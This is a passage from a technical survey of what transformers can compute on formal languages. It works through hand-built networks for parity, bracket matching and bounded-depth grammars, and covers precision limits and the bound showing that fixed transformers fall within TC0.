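| Symbol | marker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $i/n$ | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
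| $(-1)^i$ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Flag after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the odd head | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Weight in the even head | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

The odd head outputs $0.294 \times 1/6 = 0.0489$ and the even head outputs $-0.040 \times 1/6 = -0.0066$. Their sum, 0.0423, is positive, so the network outputs "odd", with a probability of 0.511. If the last bit were a 1, the flag would move to position 4 and the sum would be −0.0423.

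For any even $n$, the sum is $\pm 2\tanh(1)/n^2$, or about $\pm 1.5/n^2$, positive for odd counts and negative for even ones. One factor of $1/n$ comes from the height of the flag and the other from averaging it over $n$ positions. For 999 bits, the score is 0.0000015 away from zero. Hahn's lemma allows a margin of order $1/n$, so it does not force this network's margin to be this small.

### What the two-layer network takes for granted

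The entry $i/n$ depends on the length of the input. At position 3 it is 0.5 in the example, but it would be 0.003 in an input of 1,000 tokens. The encodings must therefore be recomputed for every new length, and $n$ isn't available in advance to a language model that reads from left to right. Chiang and Cholak admit that this entry isn't standard, but defend it as reasonable and extremely easy to compute. The network needs it because attention returns the count divided by $n$, so the index must also be divided by $n$ before the two can be compared.

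Layer normalisation can remove the other weakness, the vanishing margin, by the rescaling described earlier. Because it also subtracts the vector's mean, Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, which keeps the mean at zero. The rescaling doesn't change the answers, because their feed-forward networks have no constant terms and therefore scale their output by the same factor as their input. Chiang and Cholak then add a layer that keeps the final score $s$ and its negative and sets everything else to zero. In a vector of 18 entries, normalisation turns $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$ into $(3, -3, 0, \dots, 0)$ for every positive $s$. At every length, doubling the 3 gives a cross-entropy of 0.0025, and larger multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

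This works for any transformer that recognises a language, but not with the small constant that real implementations add to the denominator. With a constant of 0.00001, the value Chiang and Cholak used in training, the same step would raise a score of 0.0000015 only to about 0.0005. In their tests of the hand-built network, a positive constant improved the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still climbed towards that of a coin flip on longer strings.

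The weights also have to be very accurate. The weight that produces $c/n$ should equal 1. If it is 1.001, the network's target position becomes $1.001c$, and when there are more than 500 ones, that is closer to $c+1$, which has the wrong parity, than to $c$. Chiang and Cholak varied this weight and found that the cross-entropy oscillated so fast that gradient descent would struggle to recover the right value even from nearby. When they trained a transformer with the same layers, heads and encodings from scratch, it didn't learn parity under any setting they tried.

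Chiang and Cholak also built a network by hand for FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. It is correct at every length because every position except the first contributes exactly zero to the answer. A trained network doesn't have these exact zeros, since its vectors start out random in every entry, so the other positions can outweigh the first symbol on long strings. Chiang and Cholak found that networks trained on shorter strings gave less attention to the first symbol of 1,000-bit strings. Multiplying the attention scores by $\ln n$, which fixed the problem in training, also keeps the margin from shrinking in the hand-built network, whose final score stays between 1/4 and 1/2 in absolute value at every length.

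### Looking up a position by its index

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collected techniques for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. One of them finds a position by its index without needing $i/n$. To find position $q$, a head needs a score that falls as $j$ moves away from $q$, such as

$$-(q-j)^2 = -q^2 + 2qj - j^2$$

The score $-(q-j)^2$ expands to $-q^2 + 2qj - j^2$. The $-q^2$ term doesn't affect the softmax output, because it is the same for every position $j$. The other two terms are the dot product of a query $(q, 1)$ and a key $(2j, -j^2)$, so a head can compute them if the positional encoding contains $j$ and $j^2$. For $q = 3$, these dot products at positions 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so the largest is at position 3.

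Dividing the query by $n$ doesn't move the peak. Attention can compute this scaled query because a uniform average over a string with a marker at position 0 gives the last position both $c/n$ and $1/n$. The scores in the next layer are then $(2cj - j^2)/n$, which peak at $j = c$. A head with averaging hard attention copies $(-1)^c$ from that position, so two layers with a length-independent encoding compute parity. Ordinary hard attention can't use this construction because it can't take the uniform average.

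Soft attention fails at the last step because the score at position $c$ exceeds its neighbours' scores by only $1/n$. The head therefore spreads its weight over roughly $\sqrt n$ positions on either side, both odd and even, and the signs cancel. Yang and colleagues show that softmax weights differ from hard attention weights by at most $2n e^{-g}$ in total, where $g$ is the gap between the top score and the next highest. A gap of $\ln(8N)$ is enough to recover a stored 0 or 1 at any length up to $N$.

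So the lead has to grow from $1/n$ to about $\ln n$, which means multiplying the scores by about $n \ln n$. A fixed weight can't do that at every length, and a ReLU network can't multiply $c/n$ by a number that depends on $n$, because it computes only piecewise linear functions. Later constructions for soft attention differ mainly in how they do this multiplication.

### Three layers with an encoding that ignores the length

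Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, use an encoding that depends only on $i$. Their first layer recovers whatever functions of $n$ the network needs. To obtain $g(n)$, they give position $i$ the number

$$p(i) = i\,g(i) - (i-1)\,g(i-1)$$

The terms from 1 to $n$ sum to $n\,g(n)$, so their uniform average is $g(n)$. For $g(n) = \ln n$, the first three terms are 0, 1.386 and 1.910, and their average is 1.099, which is $\ln 3$.

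The second layer uses $\ln n$ in its scores to give each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha = 1/100$. Averaging the bits with these weights gives

$$\gamma = \frac{c}{c + (n-c)\,\alpha/n} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha/c - \alpha/n}$$

This form of the count is more convenient than $c/n$ because position $i$ can carry $\alpha/i$ in its encoding and compare it with the $\alpha/c$ inside $\gamma$, so no index has to be divided by $n$. Each position $i$ computes, up to a small error, the distance between $\gamma$ and the value $\gamma$ would have if the count were $i$. The negative of this distance, $a_i$, is largest at $i = c$.

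In the third layer the scores are $a_i\,g(n)$ for a second function $g$, and the values are $(-1)^i$. Attention can now compute the product directly, because $a_i$ is in the key and $g(n)$ is in the query. If $g(n)$ is large enough, the output is close to $(-1)^c$.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer don't say how large $g(n)$ must be, but a sufficient value follows from their inequalities. Since $a_c$ exceeds every other $a_i$ by at least $1/(200n^2)$, setting $g(n) = 200n^2\ln(6n)$ is enough to bring the output within 1/3 of the right sign. For 1,000 bits, this is about 1.7 billion.

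There is no position 0 here, so the network handles strings without ones separately. It computes $1/(2n) - c/n$, which is positive only if $c = 0$, and outputs the larger of this number and the head's result. The margin is therefore still only $1/(2n)$ for strings with no ones or a single 1, but for strings with many ones it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

The design also doesn't work with a causal mask. Computing $a_i$ requires $\gamma$ at every position $i$, and under a mask a position in the middle of the string cannot attend to later positions.

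### Four layers with ordinary softmax and a causal mask

Under a causal mask, only the last position has access to the full count, so its query has to contain both the count and the large multiplier. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga) uses an extra attention layer to multiply the two. One of the construction's four layers prepares the input. The other three compute the parity and are easier to explain first.

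The earliest of the three repeats the weighted average from the previous construction, multiplied by ten, but only at the last position:

$$\gamma = \frac{10}{1 + \rho}, \qquad \rho = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

It needs no preliminary layer to find $\ln n$, because the last position is position $n$ and its encoding can include $\ln n$. The value of $\gamma$ is between 5 and 10 for every length.

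The next layer uses $\gamma$ as the query and $\ln i$ as the key. The weight of position $i$ before normalisation is $e^{\gamma \ln i} = i^\gamma$. With $i^{10}$ as the value, the head returns

$$\Gamma = \frac{1^{\gamma+10} + \dots + n^{\gamma+10}}{1^{\gamma} + \dots + n^{\gamma}} \approx n^{10}\,\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma+11} = n^{10} f(\rho), \qquad f(\rho) = \frac{11+\rho}{21+11\rho}$$

The approximation comes from replacing the sums with integrals, and the proof also tracks the smaller terms. The result is a very large power of $n$ times a function of the count, and no feed-forward network has to do the multiplication. For example, if $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, raising the count from 10 to 11 changes $f(\rho)$ by 0.00002 but changes $\Gamma$ by about $2 \times 10^{25}$.

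The last layer looks up position $c$ by squared distance. Let $v_i$ be the value that $f(\rho)$ would have if the count were $i$, computed from a straight-line approximation to $f$, so that it is a constant times $1/i$ plus a term that depends only on $n$. The desired score is

$$-n^{10}\left(f(\rho) - v_i\right)^2$$

As in the *Cookbook*'s lookup, we can expand the square and drop the terms that are the same at every position. This leaves a dot product between the key $(1/i, 1/i^2)$ and numbers available at the last position, including $\Gamma$. For long enough strings, the score at position $c$ exceeds every other score by an amount of order $n^6$, so the head returns almost exactly $(-1)^c$.

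The proof can control the errors from the straight-line approximation and the smaller terms in $\Gamma$ only if $c$ is at least 1 and at most some small fraction of $n$. The first of the four layers ensures this by splitting the string into $M$ strings, where $M$ is a fixed even number. String $r$ keeps the bits whose position leaves remainder $r$ when divided by $M$, replaces the others with zeros, and adds a 1 at position $r+1$.

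With $M = 4$, for example, 10110111 becomes the four strings 10010001, 11000000, 00100100 and 00110010. These have 3, 2, 2 and 3 ones, or 10 in all, compared with 6 in the original. Adding an even number of ones leaves the parity unchanged. Every string has at least one 1, and with a large enough $M$ none has too many. $M$ heads then compute the $M$ parities in parallel, and a feed-forward network combines them. The number of gates is fixed because $M$ is fixed.

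Because every output is close to +1 or −1, the margin doesn't shrink. Hahn's lemma doesn't apply, since entries such as $i^{10}$ are unbounded.

### What each construction costs

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* also describes a two-layer network from the *Cookbook* that works under a causal mask with no positional encoding except a special marker at the start. The network needs averaging hard attention and layer normalisation without the added constant.

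A network can compute parity without a positional encoding that separates odd positions from even ones, because the number of ones is even exactly when some prefix of the string, possibly the empty one, contains half of them. The network can therefore search for such a prefix. In 10111, which has four ones, the prefix 101 has two. In 10110, which has three ones, no prefix has one and a half.

The *Cookbook* offers the *layer-norm hash* for such comparisons. Under a causal mask, position $i$ can compute $x/i$ for a count $x$, and $1/i$ by averaging over the marker, but the denominator differs between positions. Normalising the vector $(x/i,\, 1/i,\, -x/i,\, -1/i)$ cancels the denominator, so equal counts give equal vectors at every position. The dot product of two such vectors reaches its maximum, 4, when the counts are equal, but it can be only slightly smaller when they differ. For counts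 of 100 and 101 it is about 3.99999998, which single-precision arithmetic can't distinguish from 4. Soft attention would give the two positions practically equal weights.

| Network | Layers | Attention | Positional encoding | Mask | Layer normalisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | soft | $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$ | none | not needed | margin shrinks like $1/n^2$ |
| Yang and colleagues (*Cookbook*) | 2 | averaging hard | none, only a start marker | causal | without the added constant | no soft attention version |
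| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | soft | depends only on $i$ | none | none | multiplier of order $n^2 \ln n$, and a margin of $1/(2n)$ on some strings |
| *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* | 4 | soft | depends only on $i$, grows like $i^{10}$ | causal or none | none | very large encodings and scores |

A compiler can also set the weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote one that turns programs in a language called ALTA into transformer weights, and used it to show that transformers can represent a parity algorithm that works for inputs of any length.

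All four networks in the table also need arithmetic whose precision grows with the input. Chiang and Cholak's network must distinguish $c/n$ from $(c+1)/n$. The usual 16-bit floating-point format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so some of these fractions become equal once $n$ exceeds 2,048. Single precision, with 24 digits, keeps them distinct until $n$ reaches about 17 million. In the four-layer network, the scores of position $c$ and its neighbour differ by only about one part in $c^2$, so the count needs roughly twice as many digits. The numbers can also overflow, since $i^{10}$ exceeds the largest single-precision number after about position 7,100.

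Li and Cotterell's result, described earlier, implies that some growth in precision is unavoidable for soft attention with strict masks and no positional encodings.

*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) constructs, for every $p$, a version of the equality test (are two strings identical?) that a one-layer soft attention transformer can compute with $p$ bits of fixed-point precision but not with $p-1$. The proof that $p-1$ bits are too few uses communication complexity, which gives no such threshold for parity, in either precision or number of heads.

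## Matching brackets with bounded and unbounded nesting

A network that computes parity only has to count. Checking brackets takes counting and a second operation, finding the opening bracket that each closing bracket closes. The counting condition is the rule for Dyck-1, that the depth (the number of unclosed brackets) never drops below zero and finishes at zero. The type condition is that each closing bracket has the same type as its partner. The string "([()])" meets both:

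| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | ) |
| Depth after the symbol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position of the partner | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The depths satisfy the counting condition, and every pair matches in type. Swapping the last two symbols gives "([())]", which has the same depths but is invalid because the ")" at position 5 is paired with the "[" at position 2.

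### Counting by averaging

Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, so only the counting condition matters, and attention can check it with uniform averages. Each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1. With a causal mask and all scores equal to zero, the head at position $i$ returns $d_i/i$, where $d_i$ is the depth after position $i$. The feed-forward network then computes $\max(0, -d_i/i)$, which is positive only where the depth is negative. A second layer averages these numbers at the last position, $n$. The string is valid exactly when this average and $d_n/n$ are both zero.

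On "())(", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The third position produces 1/3 and the others produce 0, so the second layer's average is 1/12. The final depth is 0, but the nonzero average shows that the depth fell below zero at some point.

The heads give every position the same score, so averaging hard attention and soft attention return the same numbers. Yang and colleagues include a two-layer network for Dyck-1 in the *Cookbook*, and *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) verifies it. The network's weights don't depend on input length, and it too accepts a string exactly when two output numbers are both zero.

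The weakness is again that the margin shrinks as strings get longer. If the depth of a 1,000-bracket string is negative only at the second-to-last position, where it is −1, the second average is $1/(999 \times 1{,}000)$, or about 0.000001. Some shrinkage is unavoidable for any network that Hahn's lemma covers, because reversing one bracket of a valid string always makes it invalid.

### Several types of bracket

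With two or more bracket types, the network also has to compare each closing bracket with its partner. A single attention layer of fixed size can't do this. In the communication argument described earlier, suppose Alice holds the first half of a string, all opening brackets, and Bob holds the second half, all closing brackets. For the string to be balanced, Bob's types must mirror Alice's exactly, and checking this takes as many bits of communication as Alice has brackets. Yang and colleagues cite the resulting bound, that a one-layer transformer can recognise Dyck languages only if its size grows at least in proportion to the string length.

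More layers avoid this obstacle. Dyck-$k$ is in TC0 for every $k$, as a direct construction shows. Majority gates can count, so a circuit of constant depth can compute the depth after every position. An opening bracket at $i$ and a closing bracket at $j$ are partners exactly when

- the depth after $j$ is one less than the depth after $i$, and
- no position between them has a depth below the depth after $i$.

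The circuit tests all pairs of symbols at once, about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 symbols, and checks that all partners agree in type. As the input gets longer, the number of gates grows polynomially and the number of gate layers stays constant.

Hard attention can't recognise even Dyck-1, but the TC0 bound doesn't rule out a soft attention network with a constant number of layers that matches brackets at any depth. Other theories lead to different conclusions. In bounded attention prefix oracles, one of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, only a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of symbols can pass from the first part of a string to the second. Every regular language is easy under this theory, including brackets with a depth limit. Unbounded brackets are hard, and the depth alone can take about $\log_2 n$ bits to pass on. Unlike TC0, this theory has no proven relation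 to transformers.

### Matching from the inside out

Hard attention can match brackets when the nesting depth is limited. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) studied Dyck-$(k,D)$, the set of correctly matched strings with $k$ bracket types and a nesting depth of at most $D$. They chose it partly because sentences in human languages rarely nest more than three levels deep. They built a hard attention network with $D+1$ layers that recognises this language for strings of any length.

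Each position $i$ stores its bracket type, whether the bracket opens or closes, the number $i/n$, and two bits that record whether it has been matched and whether it has detected an error. The first $D$ layers are identical. In each, one head copies the position's own vector, one reads the nearest unmatched position to the left, and one reads the nearest unmatched position to the right. The left head gives position $j$ the score $j/n - m_j$, where $m_j$ is 1 if $j$ already has a match and 0 otherwise. Unmatched positions therefore score higher than matched ones, and the nearest unmatched position scores highest.

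The feed-forward network then compares each unmatched opening bracket with the nearest unmatched bracket to its right, and each unmatched closing bracket with the nearest one to its left. If the two brackets face opposite ways, the network matches them when they have the same type and records an error at both positions when they don't. If they face the same way, nothing changes.

On "([()])", with $D = 3$, the positions go through these states:

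| | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | unmatched | unmatched | matched | matched | unmatched | unmatched |
| After layer 2 | unmatched | matched | matched | matched | matched | unmatched |
| After layer 3 | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched |

In the first layer, the "[" at position 2 stays unmatched because the next bracket to its right is another opening bracket. The second layer ignores the pair between it and the "]", so it matches the two square brackets. The fourth layer accepts if no position has an error or lacks a match.

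The invalid string "([())]" looks the same after layer 1. Layer 2 compares the "[" with a ")" and marks both as errors, which the last layer detects.

The design also enforces the depth limit. Each layer removes one level of nesting, so "(((())))" still has an unmatched outer pair after three layers, and the network rejects it. The number of layers depends on the depth but not on the length of the string. Hahn's impossibility proof uses strings whose depth grows in proportion to $n$, so no fixed number of such layers would be enough.

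Yao and colleagues also proved that, to recognise brackets of depth 2, hard attention needs precision that grows at least as fast as $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. With fewer bits, the activations can take so few different values that one can fix a small share of the brackets, in matched groups, and make every head attend only to fixed positions. The network then cannot detect an error anywhere else.

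This theorem can't hold for every tie-breaking rule. The star-free result for hard attention showed that a network without positional encodings can recognise brackets of any fixed depth if ties go to the nearest earlier position, and such a network's activations take only finitely many values. The proof by Yao and colleagues ranks activation values by their scores, so it doesn't cover rules that break ties by position. Without such a rule, a network must use the positional encoding to find the nearest position, which takes about $\log n$ bits.

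### Finding the partner in two layers

Their second construction has two layers whatever the depth limit. It *generates* Dyck-$(k,D)$, meaning that, for some positive threshold, a string belongs to the language exactly when the model gives every symbol in it at least that probability. To do this, the model must identify the innermost open bracket, which is the top of the stack.

The first layer counts depth by uniform averaging, as in the Dyck-1 network, and gets $d_i/i$. The feed-forward network then forms the pair $(D+2-d_i,\; d_i)/i$. Normalising this pair to length 1 cancels the denominator, as in the layer-norm hash in the *Cookbook*. The resulting vector depends only on depth, not on position, and points in a different direction for each depth.

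In the second layer, position $i$ looks for the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. Writing $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the rescaled pair and $o_j$ for 1 if position $j$ holds an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$20D^2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j$$

The first term is largest when the depths agree, the last favours opening brackets, and $j/n$ favours recent ones. For $D = 3$ and $n = 6$, leaving out the start marker, the scores at position 4 of "([()" are:

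| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ( | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from position 4 | 171.7 | 182.3 | 168.7 | 180.7 |

The head selects the "[" at position 2. The depth is 2, below the limit of 3, so the feed-forward network allows "]" or any opening bracket.

Although Yao and colleagues call this a soft attention network, they describe the second layer's head as a hard attention head. As in the parity lookup, the difference matters on long inputs. In "()()()…", the scores of successive opening brackets differ by only $2/n$, so soft attention again needs a multiplier that grows roughly like $n \log n$. Yao and colleagues give a multiplier of this kind for converting their layered network to soft attention.

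Each position in the transformer stores only its own bracket's type, which takes about $\log_2 k$ numbers, plus a few for depth and position. A recurrent network reads the string once and must store the whole stack as it goes, which takes about $D\log_2 k$ bits. With 128 types and depth 15, that is 105 bits, whereas the transformer stores 7 numbers for the type. Yao and colleagues point out that the transformer needs precision that grows like $\log n$, while the recurrent network needs only fixed precision, and that the transformer's running time grows with the square of the string's length, while the recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length.

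### Removing the depth limit

The same two layers can generate Dyck-$k$ with no depth limit if the network also receives the length $n$ as an input. Yao and colleagues replace $D$ with $n$ in the formula for the depth vectors, which gives each depth that a string of length $n$ can reach its own direction. Two extra heads in the first layer supply $n/i$ and $1/i$.

The directions are now much closer together. The dot product for two different depths may be little more than $1/(10n^2)$ below the value for matching depths, so the term that favours recent brackets has to be smaller still. Yao and colleagues use $j/n^3$. With 1,000 symbols, the head may have to choose between two opening brackets whose scores are both about 22 and differ by 0.000000002. Single-precision arithmetic can't distinguish those scores, and softmax would need an enormous multiplier to favour the higher one.

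This network doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem on bracket prediction, because it relies on a kind of normalisation that Hahn's lemma excludes. It settles the theoretical question for transformers that know $n$ and have a head sharp enough to select one position. It is less convincing as a description of what training might find, and Yao and colleagues themselves doubt that networks would learn it effectively.

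### Trained networks on bounded brackets

To test the bounded case, Yao and colleagues trained small transformers with one causal head per layer on Dyck-(8,10), which has eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Training strings had up to 700 symbols, and test strings had 701 to 1,400. They counted a closing bracket as correct if the model gave the right type more than 80 per cent of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets.

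On strings of the training lengths, networks with two or more layers were almost perfect with any of three positional encodings. On longer strings, the only encoding that worked was a single number proportional to the position ($i/6000$), and networks using it stayed almost perfect even with ten layers. Sine and cosine encodings failed, and so did encodings learned separately for each position, which get no training beyond position 700. The idea for the successful encoding came from the theory, where both constructions compare positions by size.

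Two-layer transformers also needed less memory than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. To exceed 95 per cent accuracy on the longer strings, the transformers needed 30 numbers per position and the LSTMs needed 50. Across 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and nesting up to depth 15, the transformers scored above 94 per cent on strings about twice as long as those in training. LSTMs with no more than 50 numbers per position scored below 80 per cent on the three languages that combined many bracket types with deep nesting.

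*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports similar success with 20 bracket types and depth 10. Two-layer, one-head networks with vectors of only 16 to 64 numbers correctly predicted 98.2 to 100 per cent of closing brackets when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions away. The test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings, so this result gives little evidence about how the networks handle longer inputs.

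The single-number position encoding that worked for brackets did worse than learned encodings on English. When Yao and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia text, its final validation loss was 1.55, compared with 1.31 for learned encodings.

### Cancelling pairs instead of finding them

A trained network that predicts brackets well need not look up the top of the stack. With a depth limit, it can work out the whole stack by counting. Give each combination of type and level its own coordinate, add 1 when a bracket of that type opens at that level, and subtract 1 when it closes. Every matched pair then cancels. For "([()", the contributions are

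$$(\text{round}, 1) + (\text{square}, 2) + (\text{round}, 3) - (\text{round}, 3) = (\text{round}, 1) + (\text{square}, 2)$$

The remaining terms are the unclosed brackets, and the one at the highest level is "[". Uniform attention can compute this sum divided by the prefix length, so no head has to select a particular position.

This method needs about $kD$ coordinates, many more than the $\log_2 k$ of the lookup method, but it avoids sharp attention. Altabaa and colleagues found that programs in C-RASP, a small programming language that moves information between positions only by counting earlier positions, can also recognise Dyck-$(k,D)$ with a number of variables proportional to $kD$.

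Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that cancellation is unavoidable for one class of network. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, with a layer normalisation that has no added constant. Let $a$ be the attention score that the last position gives to a bracket, and let $v$ be the bracket's value vector after normalisation has removed its mean. If the network predicts optimally at every length, then each matching pair satisfies

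$$e^{a_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{a_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a prefix. If each copy left a small remainder, the remainders would add up until they outweighed everything else in the vector. After normalisation, only their sum would matter, and the network could no longer identify the type of the last unclosed bracket, which it needs.

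The condition constrains scores and values together, and very different attention patterns can meet it. Uniform attention meets it if the two values are opposites. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with uniform attention, a causal mask and a start marker can generate bounded-depth brackets at any length. Their trained networks reached more than 99 per cent accuracy with attention held uniform.

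An earlier study had found that heads in trained networks often attend to the top of the stack, and Yao and colleagues' lookup construction offered an explanation. Wen and colleagues tested how typical this pattern is by training two-layer, one-head networks on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most had attention patterns that didn't follow the stack. The patterns also varied with the random starting weights. Across 40 sets of starting weights, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on the same prefix was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

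A stack-like attention pattern is therefore weak evidence about how a network matches brackets, and the lack of one doesn't show that the network fails to track them. Inspecting the weights one matrix at a time isn't conclusive either, because Wen and colleagues proved that two networks made by deleting weights from the same large random network can share any single weight matrix and still compute different functions.

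Cancellation matters more for longer strings. On prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, the networks did much worse than on short ones. Networks that violated the cancellation condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss whenever putting nested, matched brackets in front of a string changed the network's predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long prefixes.

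### One level of nesting at fixed precision

The lookup and counting networks need more precision as the string grows. With fixed precision, a strict causal mask and no positional encodings, soft attention can't recognise (ab)\*, the language of brackets nested one level deep, where a opens and b closes. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* shows that adding heads that see only the preceding symbol lets the network recognise one level but not two.

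With one level of nesting, matching needs only local checks. The string must start with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb. A local head can detect a double letter, and a global head can determine whether one has occurred.

With at most two levels of nesting, a string that starts with a and ends with b is valid exactly when the doubles aa and bb alternate, with aa first and bb last. The string aababb is valid because it contains aa and then bb. The string aaabbb contains aa twice before the first bb and reaches depth 3. When a second aa appears, the network therefore has to determine whether the previous double was aa or bb. Global heads at fixed precision can detect that a double occurred earlier, but not that it was the most recent one.

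The paper tests this prediction with five-layer networks, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. In one set of networks without positional encodings, half of the heads could attend only to the preceding symbol and the rest could attend to the whole prefix. The best of these networks made no mistakes on (ab)\* at any tested length. With two levels of nesting, the best run was perfect only up to 126 symbols, and the average accuracy was 90 per cent. Networks with only global heads averaged 67 per cent on two levels, although one run was perfect up to 320 symbols.

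Networks with rotary positional encodings, a common scheme based on relative distance, and heads that saw only the last four symbols classified every two-level test string correctly up to length 500. This appears to contradict the theory, but five such layers can carry information from at most the last 20 symbols, so the networks would miss an error near the start of a long string. Their perfect score must come from test strings whose errors happened to be detectable near the end.

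### Grammars with a fixed depth

A grammar can generate nested brackets with a single nonterminal symbol $S$, but natural sentences combine many kinds of phrase. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies context-free grammars in which every derivation takes exactly $d$ levels, from the start symbol down to the words. It constructs a transformer with $d$ attention blocks, followed by $5d+7$ feed-forward layers, that assigns a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ to impossible next words after any valid prefix.

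Like the layered bracket network, the construction works outwards from the innermost parts. In each block, attention gathers the symbols that belong to one phrase, and the feed-forward network looks up which larger unit they form. The next block combines those units. A finite-state machine for the same grammar would need a separate state for every combination of unfinished phrases, so its number of states would grow exponentially with $d$. An earlier construction for parsing context-free grammars with a transformer needed many more layers, because their number grew with the length of the sentence.

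The saving depends on a strong simplification, in which the attention weights follow from positions alone and each block has a separate head for every possible shape of derivation tree. This works when a grammar allows few shapes, even if it generates a huge number of sentences. It would work badly for brackets, where the network has to find the shape. Strings of 20 brackets with a depth of at most 3 have 4,181 nesting patterns, and the number grows exponentially with the length. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their bounds are loose for real collections of parsed sentences. Their grammars also generate only finitely many sentences, so the theorem bounds the size of the network needed for a given grammar but does not establish whether one network can handle every length.

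## Nested formulas and how depth must grow

Checking that a formula's brackets match is easier than working out whether the formula is true. Take $((1 \wedge 0) \vee 1) \wedge \neg(0 \vee 0)$, where 1 means true, 0 means false, and $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". Once a network has found the partner of every bracket, it can check all the pairs at the same time. But whether the expression in an outer pair of brackets is true depends on the expressions nested inside it, which depend on those nested inside them.

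Chiang (2024) notes in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that checking the syntax of nested formulas is equivalent to recognising a Dyck language, which transformers can do. Deciding whether a formula is true is *NC1-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NC1. A fixed transformer with realistic arithmetic can only compute functions in TC0, so it can't evaluate formulas of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

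### Why a fixed transformer fits inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the TC0 bound from averaging hard attention to soft attention. They assume that every number in the network has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. That many bits are enough to encode a position or point to a few others, but not to store the whole input in one vector.

Most of the simulation uses lookup tables of polynomial size, as the AC0 simulation of hard attention did. Tables can supply the attention scores, the products of weights and values, and the feed-forward step. They can't supply the sum over all $n$ positions, which has far too many possible inputs.

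One simple way to compute the sum with majority gates is to write each number in unary. To add 3, 1 and 2, small tables turn them into 111, 100 and 110, and the sum is the number of ones on these nine wires. Six wires carry a one, so of the threshold gates described earlier for parity, $T_1$ to $T_6$ are on and $T_7$ to $T_9$ are off. A few ordinary gates turn this pattern into 110, which is 6 in binary. For $n$ numbers of $c \log_2 n$ bits, the method needs about $n^{c+1}$ wires, but the number of gate layers does not depend on $n$.

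Softmax weights can cover too wide a range to write in unary, since a floating-point exponent of $\log_2 n$ bits allows numbers as large as $2^n$. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore add floating-point numbers approximately, dropping very small terms as a computer does. This also takes a constant number $d_\oplus$ of gate layers.

One attention layer then needs three gate layers for the scores, $d_\oplus$ for the normalising sum, three for the weighted values, $d_\oplus$ for their sum and three for the feed-forward step. The embedding takes another three, so a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a threshold circuit of depth

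$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,L$$

For 24 layers this is $219 + 48\,d_\oplus$, whether the input has a hundred symbols or a billion. Only the number of gates grows.

The depth stays constant because attention handles all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They also stress that the bound is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule out real transformers solving hard problems on short inputs.

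### How much the precision matters

Any proof that depth must grow has to limit the arithmetic in some way. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* shows that if the numbers are exact fractions and the feed-forward step can be any function, one layer of averaging hard attention can recognise every formal language, even undecidable ones.

The construction uses prime numbers. Position $i$ holds $1/p_i$ if its bit is 1, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime, and 0 otherwise. For 1011, the head adds up

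$$\frac12 + \frac15 + \frac17 = \frac{59}{70}$$

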